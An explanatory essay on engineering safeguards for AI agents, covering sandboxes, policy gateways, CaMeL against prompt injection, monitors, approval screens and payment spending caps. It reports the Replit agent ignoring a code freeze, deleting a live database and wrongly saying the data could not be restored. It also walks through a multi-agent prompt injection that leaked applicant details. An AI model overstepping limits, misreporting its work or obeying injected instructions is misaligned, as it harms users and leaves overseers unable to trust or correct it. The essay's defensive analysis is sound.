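In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

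Fortune (2025) reports that the agent had also been told not to proceed without human approval. No software enforced Lemkin's instruction. The app used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had permission to change it. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

Replit responded by separating the two databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the live data but cannot change the original. The agent could misunderstand the same careless request just as badly today without deleting any live records.

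People still approve some changes. If the agent removes a column from the test database, publishing the app removes it from the live one too. Before this happens, Replit warns the user about changes that could destroy data, lets them try the changes on a copy, and waits for approval. Making this decision once per release, with that warning, is probably a better use of attention than approving every command. But separating the databases did not address one of Lemkin's complaints. SaaStr noted after the changes that users still could not enforce a freeze on the code itself.

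### Sandboxes, tool permissions and policy checks

Replit's restriction is a tool permission, which determines which tools an agent can use. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run programs but can reach only the files and internet addresses its operator allows. A policy check examines the details of each request, such as the amount of a payment, to decide whether to allow it.

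In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker describes running an agent in a sandbox with a single opening, called a gateway. Every request to an outside tool has to pass through the gateway, where software checks it against a policy. The agent can't bypass the gateway because the sandbox blocks its messages to any other address. Brooker works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, which sells the products described.

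Brooker gives the example of an agent that may issue only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The sample policy code in the same article allows any refund under $500. On its own, this code would allow two $499 refunds on the same $20 order. The sample is only meant to show the format, but a company that copied it would not enforce the rule in the text. The gateway would need access to order records to enforce that rule.

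Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Sandboxes also can't block only the bad uses of something they permit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. If the agent follows an attacker's instructions, it can still send out confidential data in a message that looks normal. To prevent this, the software has to track where the contents of the message came from.

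### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks this. It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. It uses two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose the bill-paying firm tells its agent to pay the invoice that arrived from the stationer today.

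1. The first model sees only the firm's request. It writes a short plan in code: find the email, read the amount due, pay the stationer that amount.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the amount. It has no access to any tools, so it can't pay anyone.
3. The program carries out the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and checks the firm's policies before every use of a tool.

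CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than it protects the accuracy of the data. If the email contains a hidden instruction to also pay a stranger $100, the stranger isn't paid, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote it never receives the email. But if the email gives the amount as $95 instead of $90, the plan will pay $95 unless a policy prevents it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests, while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks. A later test, in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), found a much larger loss of useful work. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of newly generated cases without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but agents using CaMeL scored only 27.5% for useful work. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents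 scored 90%.

All of these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in useful work is too large to put down to chance. A company might reasonably accept less useful work from an agent that can move money, but probably not from one that summarises the news.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer as a person would. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests it on groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with a new version designed for groups. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the new version, but the drop was smaller when they ran on stronger models.

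The small drop from 0.2% to 0.0% matters because the earlier version had a real gap. The researchers built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated it as data, but the coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything in the coordinator's requests as trusted instructions, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent had followed its own rules. The new version prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

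Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where data came from and supplies the evidence for their approval screens. In a separate test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. With their best approval screen, people still approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same evidence may prevent more harm when software acts on it directly. The monitor could block unsafe actions only because the user had stated what must not leave the company.

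### Constraints that help a reviewer

Enforced rules can also make a reviewer's job easier. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested this with 11 backdoors (deliberately planted flaws) in about 500 lines of code. One version of the code followed ordinary conventions, while the other had to pass strict automatic checks, for example on what kinds of values each function could accept. The reviewer was a small AI model, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

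| Code under review | Flaws caught without a documentation tool | Flaws caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Constrained | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The improvement from 54.5% to 90.9% came from combining the constraints with a tool that looked up relevant documentation. Either one alone was enough to reach nine.

All three extra flaws that the reviewer caught because of the constraints broke project-wide rules. The ordinary version kept these rules in a separate document, while the constrained version put them next to the code they applied to, where the reviewer would see them. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from where the information appeared, as it did with Hossain and colleagues' approval screens. A team could place the rules this way without any automatic checks.

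Winninger calls the experiment preliminary. It used 11 flaws, so each flaw caught or missed changes the result by nine percentage points. An earlier version, which gave the reviewer different instructions, had the opposite result. The reviewer caught five of eight flaws in the ordinary code and four of eight in the constrained code with the tool. The constraints also caused some false alarms when the reviewer had no tool for checking suspected flaws.

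### A thousand actions, ten of them harmful

A simple calculation shows how a reviewer and a filter might work together. The numbers are assumptions.

- An agent attempts 1,000 actions. Ten are harmful, all equally so, and they are spread evenly through the work.
- A reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 20% after that. This is more generous than Anthropic's results but follows the same pattern.
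- A filter describes seven of the ten harms and blocks those seven every time. It never blocks anything else.
- The reviewer is as good at catching the harms the filter misses as at catching the others.

On average, the reviewer alone catches 22% of the harmful actions, because most of them come after the first 50 prompts.

| Safeguard | Prompts to review | Harms stopped | Harms let through |
|---|---|---|---|
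| Reviewer alone | 1,000 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| Filter alone | 0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Filter, then a reviewer for everything else | 993 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Filter, then a reviewer for 50 selected actions | 50 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

The result depends mostly on how many of the harms the filter describes. The filter alone does better than the reviewer whenever q, the share of harms it describes, is greater than c, the reviewer's average catch rate. Here q is 70% and c is 22%. A filter that described only two of the ten harms would do slightly worse than the tired reviewer. If the reviewer stayed as alert as the people who saw Hossain and colleagues' best screen, c would be 76%, and the reviewer would do slightly better than the filter.

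The last row also assumes that all three remaining harms are among the 50 actions the reviewer sees. If only one of them is, the combination lets through 2.4 harms, which is no better than having the reviewer check everything. Someone therefore has to choose the 50 well, and one option is to select actions that nobody can undo. When Anthropic had its AI model classify nearly a million actions by agents, only about eight in every 1,000 appeared irreversible, few enough that a person could read them carefully.

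The calculation probably makes the combination look better than it is, since Anthropic's testers were worse than usual at catching what the reviewing model missed. It also leaves out the legitimate actions that a safeguard wrongly blocks. If the filter stopped 0.4% of the 990 harmless actions, as Anthropic's model did with ordinary traffic, it would block about four. If reviewers refused safe requests as often as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the simplest screen, they would block 82, although those volunteers had more reason to be suspicious.

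The harms are also unlikely to be equally serious in practice. Deleting a customer database could do more damage than the other nine harms together, so a filter that covered only that deletion might still be the better safeguard.

### How agent payment systems combine the two

Companies that provide payment services for AI agents have mostly settled on having software enforce a ceiling on total spending and a person approve unusually large payments.

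Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends an hourly or daily spending limit, a list of permitted recipients, and human approval for payments above a threshold. The request goes to the approver's phone, and the payment system enforces the decision without relying on the agent's code. Using a separate device for approval helps if it shows the real transaction, which Bybit's signers could not see.

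Newton's *Handle Approvals* describes a similar arrangement. Every payment above a threshold waits until someone approves or rejects it, even if an earlier one was approved. Smaller payments go through automatically, subject to a daily limit and a list of recipients.

The ceiling and the threshold cover different mistakes. If approval starts above $200, an agent that mistakenly pays a $190 invoice fifty times never needs approval, and only the ceiling limits the loss. A $1,000 ceiling would not stop a single wrong payment of $900, but the threshold would bring it to someone's attention. A duplicate payment of $90 passes both, as it did in the earlier payment-cap example.

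Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes other triggers that companies can choose. They can require approval when requests arrive unusually fast, which might catch the repeated invoice, or when a request comes from an access key marked as belonging to an agent. A company that used only the agent condition would send every request from those keys to a person, and its approvers would probably soon behave like Claude Code's users.

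Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, lets customers cap an agent's spending per transaction, day, week and month. If an agent authorises a smart contract to withdraw money later, the full authorised amount counts towards the caps immediately. Circle warns that the caps don't restrict which contracts an agent can use, and advises customers to add a list of permitted ones.

Circle also protects the limits by requiring anyone who sets a new policy to enter a one-time code sent by email. This works only if the agent has no access to that email account, and many people give their agents access to their email.
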